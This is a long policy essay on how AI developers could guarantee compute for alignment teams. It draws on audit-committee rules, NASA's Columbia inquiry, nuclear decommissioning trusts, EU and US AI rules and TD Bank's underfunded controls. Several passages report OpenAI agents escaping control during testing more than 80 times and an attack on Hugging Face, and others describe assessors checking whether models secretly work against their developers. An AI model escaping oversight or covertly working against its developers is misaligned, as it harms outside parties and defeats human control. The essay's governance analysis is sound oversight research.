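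Committee members can't take any other pay from the company, which keeps executives off the committee. The eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a federal regulation, requires stock exchanges to refuse to list a company that doesn't comply, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. The company must also notify its exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a material breach. Suppose a finance chief refuses to pay a law firm that the committee hired to examine suspicious sales. If he persists, the company must report itself and then either pay the firm or risk losing its listing, which would cost far more than the legal fees.

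The funding rule covers outsiders and the committee's own costs, but not employees who check the company. The SEC considered making the committee responsible for the internal auditor too, but dropped the idea because most commenters did not support it. A research team on the company's payroll is much more like the internal auditor than the outside accountants.

A developer's board could set up a committee of independent directors and require the company to supply whatever compute the committee decides the alignment team needs. If a request were refused, the head of the team would take it to the committee, whose decision would be final. The sums involved make this difficult. A fifth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 is about $1.4 billion, far more than any committee spends on lawyers. Directors would hesitate to commit that much, and executives would have legitimate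 reasons to resist, since a mistake could prevent the company from building its next model. An uncapped power is easier to defend when the amounts are small, as with the compute that outside evaluators need to test a model.

### The board hears about the shortfall

The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's own body, took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Domains I and IV* (2024). The standards require the head of internal audit to judge whether the team has enough resources to carry out its plan. If it doesn't, she must work out how to get them and tell the board how the shortage will affect the team's work. The board should discuss resources with her at least once a year, and the institute calls a quarterly discussion "a leading practice".

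She must also report the team's budget, and any significant later changes to it, to the board. The institute's examples of threats to the team's independence include a budget cut so deep that the auditors can no longer do their assigned work. This is stricter than ESMA's requirement of a written explanation, because an auditor who treats a cut as a loss of independence has to raise it with the board even if the finance department has explained it well in writing.

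But the institute expects the board to "collaborate with senior management" in providing resources, and the company still pays for them. If managers refuse, the board can intervene, but the standards don't require it to. They are also professional standards, which no regulator enforces unless a law or contract adopts them.

A compute version could start with a minimum approved by the board. For example, the board might resolve that the alignment team gets at least 1,500 current-generation chips, and that executives can add to this number but can't reduce it without a board vote. Each quarter, the head of the team would tell the board how many chips arrived, which requests executives turned down, and what the team couldn't do as a result. The last item is the most useful to a director who isn't a scientist, because it can be put in plain terms, such as "We tested the method on a model a tenth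 of the size, and we don't know whether it works on the real one."

OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying only on keeping the board informed. While Sutskever led the team, he also sat on the board and could have raised the compute shortage at any meeting. One of Kahn's sources said the team was short of compute from the start, and the insiders' accounts do not mention the board stepping in. A compute floor would have helped more than Sutskever's seat did, because executives would have needed a board vote to go below it.

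### The regulator reads about the shortfall

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American trading in futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on things like oil prices or interest rates. Its rule 3.3 (17 CFR 3.3) requires the larger brokers and dealers in these markets to have a chief compliance officer who writes an annual report. According to the copy of the rule on LegalFix, a legal reference site, the report must describe the "financial, managerial, operational, and staffing resources set aside for compliance", including "any material deficiencies". The officer gives the report to the board or the company's senior officer before it goes to the CFTC. The SEC has a matching rule for dealers in swaps tied to securities, who must file the report within 30 days after the deadline for their annual financial report, according to the eCFR text.

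The CFTC's guidance on the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, also covers cuts to the compliance program since the previous report. It lets the officer give estimates where compliance shares resources with other departments, as long as the report contains enough detail for a reader to assess the company's compliance work. An alignment team on shared chips would usually be in this position.

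Managers still set the budget under this rule, but the person who ran short has to report the shortfall in writing to someone outside the company. Managers know that a regulator who sees the same deficiency in two consecutive reports will know where to send inspectors.

The compliance officer's own position is the weak point. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the board or the senior officer appoints her, approves her pay and meets with her at least once a year. A company can give these duties to the senior officer, usually its chief executive, and leave the directors out. The executive who refused her request for money may then be the first to read her complaint and may also approve her pay. This has probably softened some reports. CFTC staff found problems in many of the reports for 2018, in the part where officers discuss areas for improvement and recommend changes to the compliance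 program and its resources.

At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a log of refused requests. Each entry would record the date, the number and type of chips, the purpose, who decided and why. If a team asks for 400 chips for six weeks and gets 100 for three, it receives 50,400 of the 403,200 chip-hours it requested, or an eighth. An outsider could add up a year's entries to find the share of requested compute that the team received, without learning the size of the company's clusters or the details of any experiment.

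The log is the easiest of the arrangements to adopt, because it reserves no chips and gives nobody a veto. It is also easy to distort. A manager who wants a clean record can hint that big requests are unwelcome, and a team that wants more chips can ask for twice what it needs. Requiring a short description of each proposed experiment would limit inflated requests, but not pressure from managers.

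### The program being checked does not pay

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA appointed the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which looked back to the agency's early years, when NASA briefly had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. The human space flight program paid for the office that was supposed to check its work. By 1963 the office had disappeared from NASA's organisation charts, and for some years each program's contractors and project offices oversaw risk in a "loose federation". In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1.

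The investigators did not want the shuttle program to judge its own safety. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. They recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that alone could grant waivers, or permission to depart from a technical standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board wanted the authority to be "funded directly from NASA Headquarters", in the wording reproduced by Spaceflight Now, and to have no responsibility for the program's schedule or costs. The board also recommended an independently resourced safety office with authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

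This plan would prevent a shuttle manager under pressure to launch on time from cutting the engineers' budget or overruling them on a waiver. The engineers need both protections because the program could ignore even an excellent report if they had no say over waivers, and they couldn't pay for tests to support their decisions without their own budget.

NASA had to produce a detailed plan for the new structure before the shuttle flew again, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted annual reports to Congress afterwards. In the chapter *Organizational Structure*, an internal review of how the findings applied across the agency accepted that NASA's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center to carry out independent testing, analysis and review for programs across the agency (NASA, 2004). The center brought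 in more engineers from outside the program to work on safety questions. The investigators had asked for more than independent analysis, because a program can receive a critical analysis and fly anyway unless somebody else decides whether to grant a waiver.

An AI developer could copy the funding part by paying for alignment compute from a central account that the head of research doesn't control. OpenAI moved in the other direction in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. A central account might still achieve little, because the chief executive is responsible for the next model and its revenue, as NASA's headquarters was responsible for the shuttle's flights. To be truly separate, the money would have to come from someone whose success doesn't depend on the next release, such as a committee of outside directors, a charitable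 foundation or a government agency making a grant.

Even where separation works, engineers outside a program see less of its daily work and may learn of a problem late or misjudge how serious it is. This was part of OpenAI's argument for spreading its safety researchers across the company. But a safety team can work alongside the engineers who build a model and still receive its chips from a separate budget.

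### A trustee holds the money

A nuclear power station is expensive to dismantle, and the work is done after the plant has stopped earning money from electricity. An owner that waits until then to find the money may not have it, or may no longer exist. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore makes owners provide for the cost in advance, under 10 CFR 50.75, *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. The main methods are a single payment before the plant starts operating and a fund that the owner fills gradually. In both cases the money must be held in an account "outside the administrative control of the licensee" (the plant's owner) and separate from the owner's other assets.

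The rule sets the minimum amount by formula. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, with a thermal power between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, the owner needs $75 million plus $8,800 for each megawatt, in 1986 dollars. A 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs $101.4 million. The owner then multiplies this by 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B are the ratios of current prices to 1986 prices for labour, energy and radioactive waste burial. If, hypothetically, labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much, the multiplier is 4.54 and the minimum is about $460 million. Owners can put in more, but they can't put in less by arguing that their reactor is a special case.

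The account must be with a government agency or an institution, such as a bank, whose trust business the government supervises. The NRC wanted general terms written into the trusts so that the money would be available for its intended purpose (*Decommissioning Trust Provisions*, 2002). If the owner is not a regulated utility, the trustee may not invest in the owner's securities, so that the fund doesn't collapse along with the company. Owners report the state of the fund at least every two years, and every year when a plant is close to shutting. The NRC (1998) added these reports when electricity markets were about to be deregulated and owners could no longer assume that their customers would cover decommissioning costs. If the money is building up too slowly, the NRC can change the payment schedule.

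The NRC used the same wording on outside control in new reactor licensing rules published in March 2026 (CustomsMobile's copy). It also accepts weaker arrangements, including a guarantee from a parent company that passes a financial test. A guarantee leaves the money with the parent company until the bill is due, so it is closer to OpenAI's pledge than to a fund.

Money in a trust can still be put to other uses. Fairewinds (2016), a group critical of the nuclear industry, quoted press reports that the energy company Entergy had obtained an NRC exemption for its closed Vermont Yankee plant. The exemption let Entergy spend part of the plant's dismantling fund, then $664 million, on managing spent fuel. An NRC spokesman wrote that such exemptions "are not unprecedented". Fairewinds wanted control of these funds returned to the electricity customers who had paid into them. Still, Entergy had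 to ask an outside agency, and its request was public, so opponents could attack it.

Compute is harder to put in trust than money, because unused chip time is lost. A developer could instead put money in the trust and let the trustee rent chips when the researchers need them, but this would expose the team to changes in rental prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million rents about 5,700 chips for a year. If the price rises by 60%, as it did recently for one-year H100 contracts, the same money rents fewer than 3,600. If newer chips make older ones cheaper, it rents more.

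The other way is to reserve the cluster itself. For example, the developer could sign a three-year contract with a cloud company for 2,000 chips and transfer the contract to a trustee, who must let the alignment team use the chips. If a product then attracts more users than expected, the head of products can't reassign the chips, because the cloud company takes its instructions from the trustee.

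But the team's most valuable experiments need the developer's own models, which the company won't want to copy to a cluster it doesn't control. Jan Leike hoped to try his team's methods on GPT-5. A developer could honour the chip contract and still stop that research by refusing access to the model. Any compute trust would also have to cover access to models, under security arrangements that both the developer and the trustee accept.

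### The same refusal under each design

Suppose OpenAI's alignment researchers had asked for 400 more chips for six weeks in February 2024, and an executive had refused. The table compares what insiders described with the five designs, each adapted to compute.

| Arrangement | Who would have learned of the refusal | Who could have overruled it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's practice, according to insiders | The team and the executives | The same executives | At the next quarterly budget, if at all |
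| Committee of directors decides the amount | The directors, when the team appealed | The directors, with binding effect | Days or weeks |
| Board-approved floor with quarterly reports | The whole board | The board, by a vote | Up to three months, or sooner if the team's head complained directly |
| Logged refusals in an annual report | The chief executive or board, then a regulator | Nobody, on the strength of the report alone | About a year |
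| Separate payer | The payer | The payer | Days or weeks |
| Cluster held by a trustee | Nobody, if the experiment fitted on the reserved chips | No one would need to, within the reserve; nobody, beyond it | At once, within the reserve |

The annual report is the slowest of these rules. A company whose financial year ends in December would have reported a refusal from February 2024 in early 2025, months after OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. Refusals from the autumn of 2023 could have reached a regulator a few months before the closure, but only if the compliance officer thought them serious enough to mention. An annual report works better for a lasting shortage in a permanent office than for a short-lived research team.

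Neither a floor nor a reserved cluster would have given the team a right to 400 chips beyond its allocation, but with either it would have needed to ask for more chips less often. With 2,000 chips of its own, it could have started this experiment the same afternoon by postponing one that its researchers, rather than executives, judged less promising.

The designs also differ in what remains after a team is closed. OpenAI could have dissolved the team under any of them, unless the rule itself protected the team's existence. Directors who set the team's budget would at least have had to explain where the compute went next. A trust would have kept its chips or money, as Vermont Yankee's fund did after the plant shut, and the trustee could have offered them to whichever researchers took over the problem, inside or outside the company.

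### Objections to reserving compute

The obvious cost of reserving chips is that some sit idle. If a team has 2,000 reserved chips and uses 60% of them on average, 800 go unused. At $2 per chip-hour, those are worth about $14 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. This is a weak objection to a reserve of that size, but a much stronger one to a reserve as large as many people understood the pledge to promise. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its compute and the team had left 40% of that unused, the waste would have been more than $500 million a year.

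Lending solves much of this. Other teams could run jobs on the reserved chips when they are free, as long as the cluster's scheduling software stops those jobs when the alignment team needs the chips back. The software has to enforce this because borrowers who are close to finishing a job may be reluctant to stop. Small experiments and some data processing can tolerate interruptions, but large training runs can't easily. A company could also credit the team with unused hours and repay them later. That is riskier, because repaying a large debt of chip-hours in the fourth year would depend on the same executives the reserve is meant to restrain. The nuclear rule deals with this risk by moving the money out of the owner's hands as it accumulates.

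Executives also lose flexibility that they sometimes need for safety. A company that suddenly has to expand its monitoring, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, would want every spare chip at once, including the alignment team's. A release clause could let the chief executive borrow the chips for up to 30 days, provided he notifies the directors in writing on the first day and gets their consent to keep them longer. Emergencies could become routine, so the clause should also limit how often he can use it.

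Many boards lack the expertise to judge an alignment experiment, and directors may defer to the executives who understand the technology. Section 301 partly addresses this problem for accounting by letting the audit committee hire its own experts at the company's expense. A compute committee could have the same power. Directors also don't need to understand an experiment to notice that the team received 900 chips when the floor was 1,500.

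A board's lack of will is harder to fix. Directors who remember how OpenAI's staff rebelled when the board fired Altman are unlikely to overrule a chief executive over a few hundred chips. This is a good reason to choose rules under which a timid board does the least harm. If only a board vote can lower the team's minimum allocation, the team keeps its chips when directors do nothing. Requiring the team to appeal to the board is worse, because management's refusal then stands unless directors act.

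A reserve also needs a definition of the work it is for. If a trust deed specifies only "safety", a company could use the chips to moderate content or test next month's product, much as Altman's later wording of the pledge would have allowed. But a narrow definition can exclude useful work, because alignment research changes quickly. A workable deed would name the problem, give examples of work that does and does not qualify, and require the company to ask an outsider, such as the trustee or an independent reviewer, before using the compute for anything else.

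## What AI laws and agreements say about resources for safety

Europe and the United States have had safety duties specifically for frontier AI developers only since 2025. Most of these duties specify what a developer must test, publish or report, but not how much it must spend on doing so. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring a company's management to oversee the resources, including computing power, that go to the people managing its most serious risks.

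### Europe names compute

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of the most advanced ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not mention budgets. The practical detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that following the code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the act.

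The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers systemic risk. Under Measure 8.2, signatories must ensure that their management bodies "oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible for systemic risk. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and "computational resources". The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so a signatory can't satisfy the measure with salaries alone.

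OpenAI has signed the code, so a safety researcher there who runs short of chips can now point to a text that her employer has publicly agreed to follow, which Leike could not do in 2023. But the code's definition of a management body weakens the text, because it covers both the executives who run a company and the directors who supervise them. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for what, assigns duties to one group or the other by name, but Measure 8.2 does not, so a company could argue that its executives comply by reviewing the compute budget themselves. According to insiders, OpenAI's executives were already doing that when they refused the Superalignment team's flex requests.

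Measure 8.1 offers some protection against this. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, it gives the job of monitoring systemic risk to at least one senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, an arrangement that doesn't easily meet that condition. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring job to another executive or by showing that a different arrangement works as well.

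It is also doubtful whether Measure 8.2 would have covered the Superalignment team. The team worked on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, which is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. But the resources have to match the risks from the company's own models, including those in development, and the team was preparing for systems that nobody had begun to build. Under the measure, researchers testing oversight methods on the next model would have a good claim to compute, but those preparing for superintelligence would have a much weaker one.

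The code is more specific about the teams that evaluate models for dangerous abilities. They must have "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long test runs, several runs at once and repeats. They must also have enough time, which the code considers to be at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI reportedly gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024. Outside evaluators whom a signatory brings in must get the same compute and time. The drafters may have gone into more detail here because an evaluation team's needs are easier to estimate than an alignment team's, as the number of tests, models and repeats is known in advance.

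### What the regulator can see and punish

Each signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a report on every such model it puts on the EU market. The report must describe the access and resources given to internal and external evaluators. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. For other safety staff, including most alignment researchers, the company only has to record its key decisions on systemic risk and provide the records on request. If it halved an alignment team's compute, the AI Office would probably learn of it only by asking. The public would see at most a summary, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

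On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained powers to enforce these duties. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

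A shortage of chips for safety staff would not by itself lead to that fine, because the code is voluntary. A signatory that ignored Measure 8.2 would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the act, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the act itself, for example by failing to assess a risk because it had too little compute to run the tests. Meta never signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies outside the code must show compliance by other means, and nothing obliges them to adopt the code's wording on compute. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives companies some reason to sign.

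The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. The safety requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The companies' answers may touch on staffing or compute, but the accounts cited here don't mention a question about how a company divides its resources between safety and other work.

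Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other civil society groups. The groups wrote that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute use. Without that capacity, an official who read in a report that an evaluation team had "adequate" compute could not independently check this.

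In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the EU code and California law. In it, OpenAI commits to writing and carrying out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the code. This would help a safety team that OpenAI concluded had too little compute, but not one whose shortage executives considered justified.

### American rules and resources

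The American laws and agreements differ considerably in legal force. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply to them from January 2027. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set terms for OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

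| Instrument | Duty to fund safety work | Compute for safety named | Who checks | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 8.2 | Yes, "appropriate" resources | Yes | Management, then the AI Office | Loss of the easiest proof of compliance; a fine if the company also breaks the act |
| SB 53 | No | No | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation of the law's other duties |
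| RAISE Act | No | No | New York's attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Attorneys general's terms for OpenAI | No budget set | No | A safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, and the two attorneys general | The committee can stop a release; the attorneys general could go to court |
| White House Accord | None among the reported terms | None among the reported terms | An outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |

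SB 53 could still protect a safety budget if a company wanted it to. The law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover internal governance, but the developer chooses the content. If OpenAI promised in its framework that its alignment researchers would always have at least 1,500 current-generation chips, it would have to provide them. If it later lowered the number, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. By contrast, ESMA's guideline on significant budget cuts doesn't require firms to publish their explanation.

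The penalty is small. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million rents 2,000 chips for about ten days. A larger drawback is that the law gives companies a reason to leave numbers out. OpenAI made its 2023 pledge in a blog post, and no law of this kind penalized breaking it. A company's lawyers would probably now advise against putting such a figure in a document the company must follow.

New York's final law closely follows California's, and Illinois has its own bill, SB 315. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This would give OpenAI a single set of national rules. But a state that later wanted developers to reserve compute for safety might no longer be able to require it, and supporters of such a rule would have to persuade Congress.

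### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, had more power over the company in 2025 than any regulator. OpenAI needed to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares, and the two officials could delay or stop the plan. In September 2025, after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT, they wrote to OpenAI that it and the industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "interested in the outcome" and would leave "the how" to OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

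The October 2025 terms mostly follow that approach. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and kept a Safety and Security Committee, which can review how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can also require safety measures, including stopping a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but isn't a board member. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

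The terms Delaware's attorney general announced set no budget for safety research and reserved no compute for it. The committee can stop a model but has no stated power to allocate chips. It might gain some of that power indirectly by requiring, for example, another month of testing before a release, so that OpenAI would have to find the compute or wait. This would do little for a team studying risks several years away, because the committee would have no release to hold up on that team's behalf.

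Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company misled the public and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it was testing them under strict controls, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

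OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed steps the company had taken since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI had said before the suit that it was putting stronger controls on its agents, testing them in more isolated environments and "investing significantly more" so that it could intervene faster when models misbehave. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

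The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about conduct that harms the community at large. Neither requires a company to spend a given amount on safety, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention the 2023 compute pledge. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements by businesses, so the state might in principle use it against a company that misrepresented its safety spending. The 2023 pledge would be hard to challenge this way because OpenAI could defend several readings of it.

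The money at stake may be modest. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

A court order could matter more. California's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring system needed extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitored. Comprehensive monitoring would therefore require OpenAI to spend compute on safety, even if the order didn't mention chips. The order would not help alignment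 researchers, who might lose chips if OpenAI took the compute for monitoring from its existing safety budget.

### What the outside assessors can examine

Companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported at the time. An auditor could in theory compare a company's safety budget with its promises, but the agreement is voluntary and not legally binding. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

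The four agreements have technical scopes, which thezvi quotes at length, and none covers how OpenAI divides money, staff or compute among its teams. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

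Apollo and Transluce will also get the compute they need for their own tests. The audit committee rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly requires a company to pay for the experts who check it, but here OpenAI agrees on the amount with Apollo and Transluce. The assessment does not cover the budgets of OpenAI's own safety staff.

An assessor might still come across signs of a shortage. If Transluce found that OpenAI had skipped important tests, it could ask why, but publishing the answer would be harder. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that her team had been refused chips, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

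Altman had promised more in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-like access. The November assessors cannot see the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but argued that they did not meet Altman's pledge, because none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company was retreating from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why those conversations were happening at all.

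OpenAI has reasonable grounds to start small, because an assessor with full access could see customer data and trade secrets, and nobody has settled how such work should be done. But checking a team's compute doesn't require full access. An assessor would need the quarterly allocations, the refused requests and the reasons for refusing them, which OpenAI could provide without showing source code. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. A future agreement could cover compute decisions in the same way.

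### Proposals for a guaranteed share

Outside these laws and agreements, some researchers want developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety. The best-known proposal is in a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and two dozen co-authors. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, and argued that this spending should be comparable to spending on making AI more powerful. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

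A third of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have been worth about $1.7 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, or 12 to 25 times the share that insiders say the Superalignment team received. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because other teams' safety work would also count towards the third. Even Anthropic, which reportedly uses 6% of its research compute for safety, would have to increase that share more than fivefold.

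Supporters can argue that requiring every developer to devote a share of its resources to safety would remove much of the reason to skimp. A company that alone moved a third of its research budget to safety would fall behind, and executives who think the developer with the most compute will win would never accept that. It would lose much less ground if its main rivals had to do the same, but only if the rule reached all of them. A law that covered American companies and left out Chinese ones would give the Americans a strong argument against it, and a voluntary pledge by one company would bring none of this benefit.

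The money might also arrive faster than researchers could use it. A budget of $1.7 billion a year would have given each of the 25 or so members of the Superalignment team nearly $70 million worth of compute. Much of it would probably have been wasted, since Leike said in 2023 that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. ptd's proposal to tie the share to model capability would partly solve this problem by giving developers time to hire people and plan experiments.

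The definition of safety would matter even more than the percentage. The problems that Bengio and his co-authors listed include making models more robust, making them easier to interpret, and testing them for dangerous abilities. Robustness work also makes a chatbot more reliable for paying customers. With a definition that broad, a company might reach a third mostly by reclassifying work it was already doing. With a narrow definition, a much smaller share would produce more new alignment research, but a regulator would need specialists to decide which experiments qualified.

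A rule that required companies to spend a third of their resources on safety would be easier to check than one that required a few percent. If audited records could identify safety work with the error of around 6% that Dean and Larsen expected for capability research, an auditor could distinguish a company that spent 10% on safety from one that spent 33%, but could not reliably distinguish 1% from 6%. The few published and reported shares fall between 1% and 6%.

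## What enforcement cases and statistical studies show about underfunded oversight

OpenAI has not released the budgets, requests and replies that would show why its Superalignment team was short of compute. Similar records are public for a few companies that underfunded a control function, because investigators had the legal power to demand them. One of the fullest sets concerns TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy that included laundering money and failing to maintain proper controls against it.

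### TD Bank's flat budget

Criminals try to make illegal earnings look legitimate by passing them through ordinary bank accounts. American banks must watch for this and report suspicious customers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A large bank does much of this monitoring with software that checks transactions against a set of rules, called scenarios. A scenario might flag any personal account that receives $10,000 within five days. An analyst reviews each alert and decides whether to investigate. Every new scenario creates more work for the analysts, so a bank that wants to hold down costs has a reason not to add any.

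TD's parent group in Toronto expected each department to keep its budget flat, even though the group's revenue was growing. Executives called this the "flat cost paradigm", according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted as part of its plea. The group spent less on American money-laundering controls in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while the American bank's profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the executive responsible for that budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget stayed essentially flat.

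In its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers". TD accepted only the facts in its plea and neither admitted nor denied the rest, including this finding.

The largest gap in TD's controls was that, from about 2011, the software did not monitor domestic electronic transfers between banks, most checks and several other kinds of payment. Between January 2018 and April 2024, this left 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value unmonitored, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion.

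Most of that money was probably legitimate, since domestic electronic transfers include wages and household bills. The unchecked transactions averaged about $1,250, compared with about $5,000 for those the software checked. Nobody at the bank systematically reviewed the choice of what to monitor for more than a decade, though an executive could have defended it as a sensible use of a small budget. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for domestic transfers, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Staff proposed new monitoring scenarios, but an executive rejected them.

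The bank had limited the software's coverage before 2014, when the period covered by the plea begins, so the flat budget did not create this gap. It did make the gap harder to close. In August 2019, executives planning the next year's budget looked for projects to postpone and chose one to develop new scenarios because it meant "a lot of work effort". The bank never completed the project.

TD's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, shows how a control can exist without working. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged personal accounts that received $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five days. But a personal customer could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so hardly any Zelle activity could trigger them. TD's customers moved more than $75 billion through the service between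 2017 and 2023. Staff asked for a scenario designed for Zelle, and in late 2021 managers replied that new scenarios were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

### From a staff shortage to laundered money

In 2018, TD had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review. FinCEN traced the backlog to a lack of staff and problems with the monitoring software.

The shortage also affected customers the bank had already decided to drop. For much of the period, one employee reviewed thousands of requests a year to close personal accounts, according to the criminal charges the Department of Justice (2024) filed against the bank's American holding company. Closing an account took nearly four months on average between 2018 and 2021. In the meantime, these customers moved another $5.16 billion through the bank.

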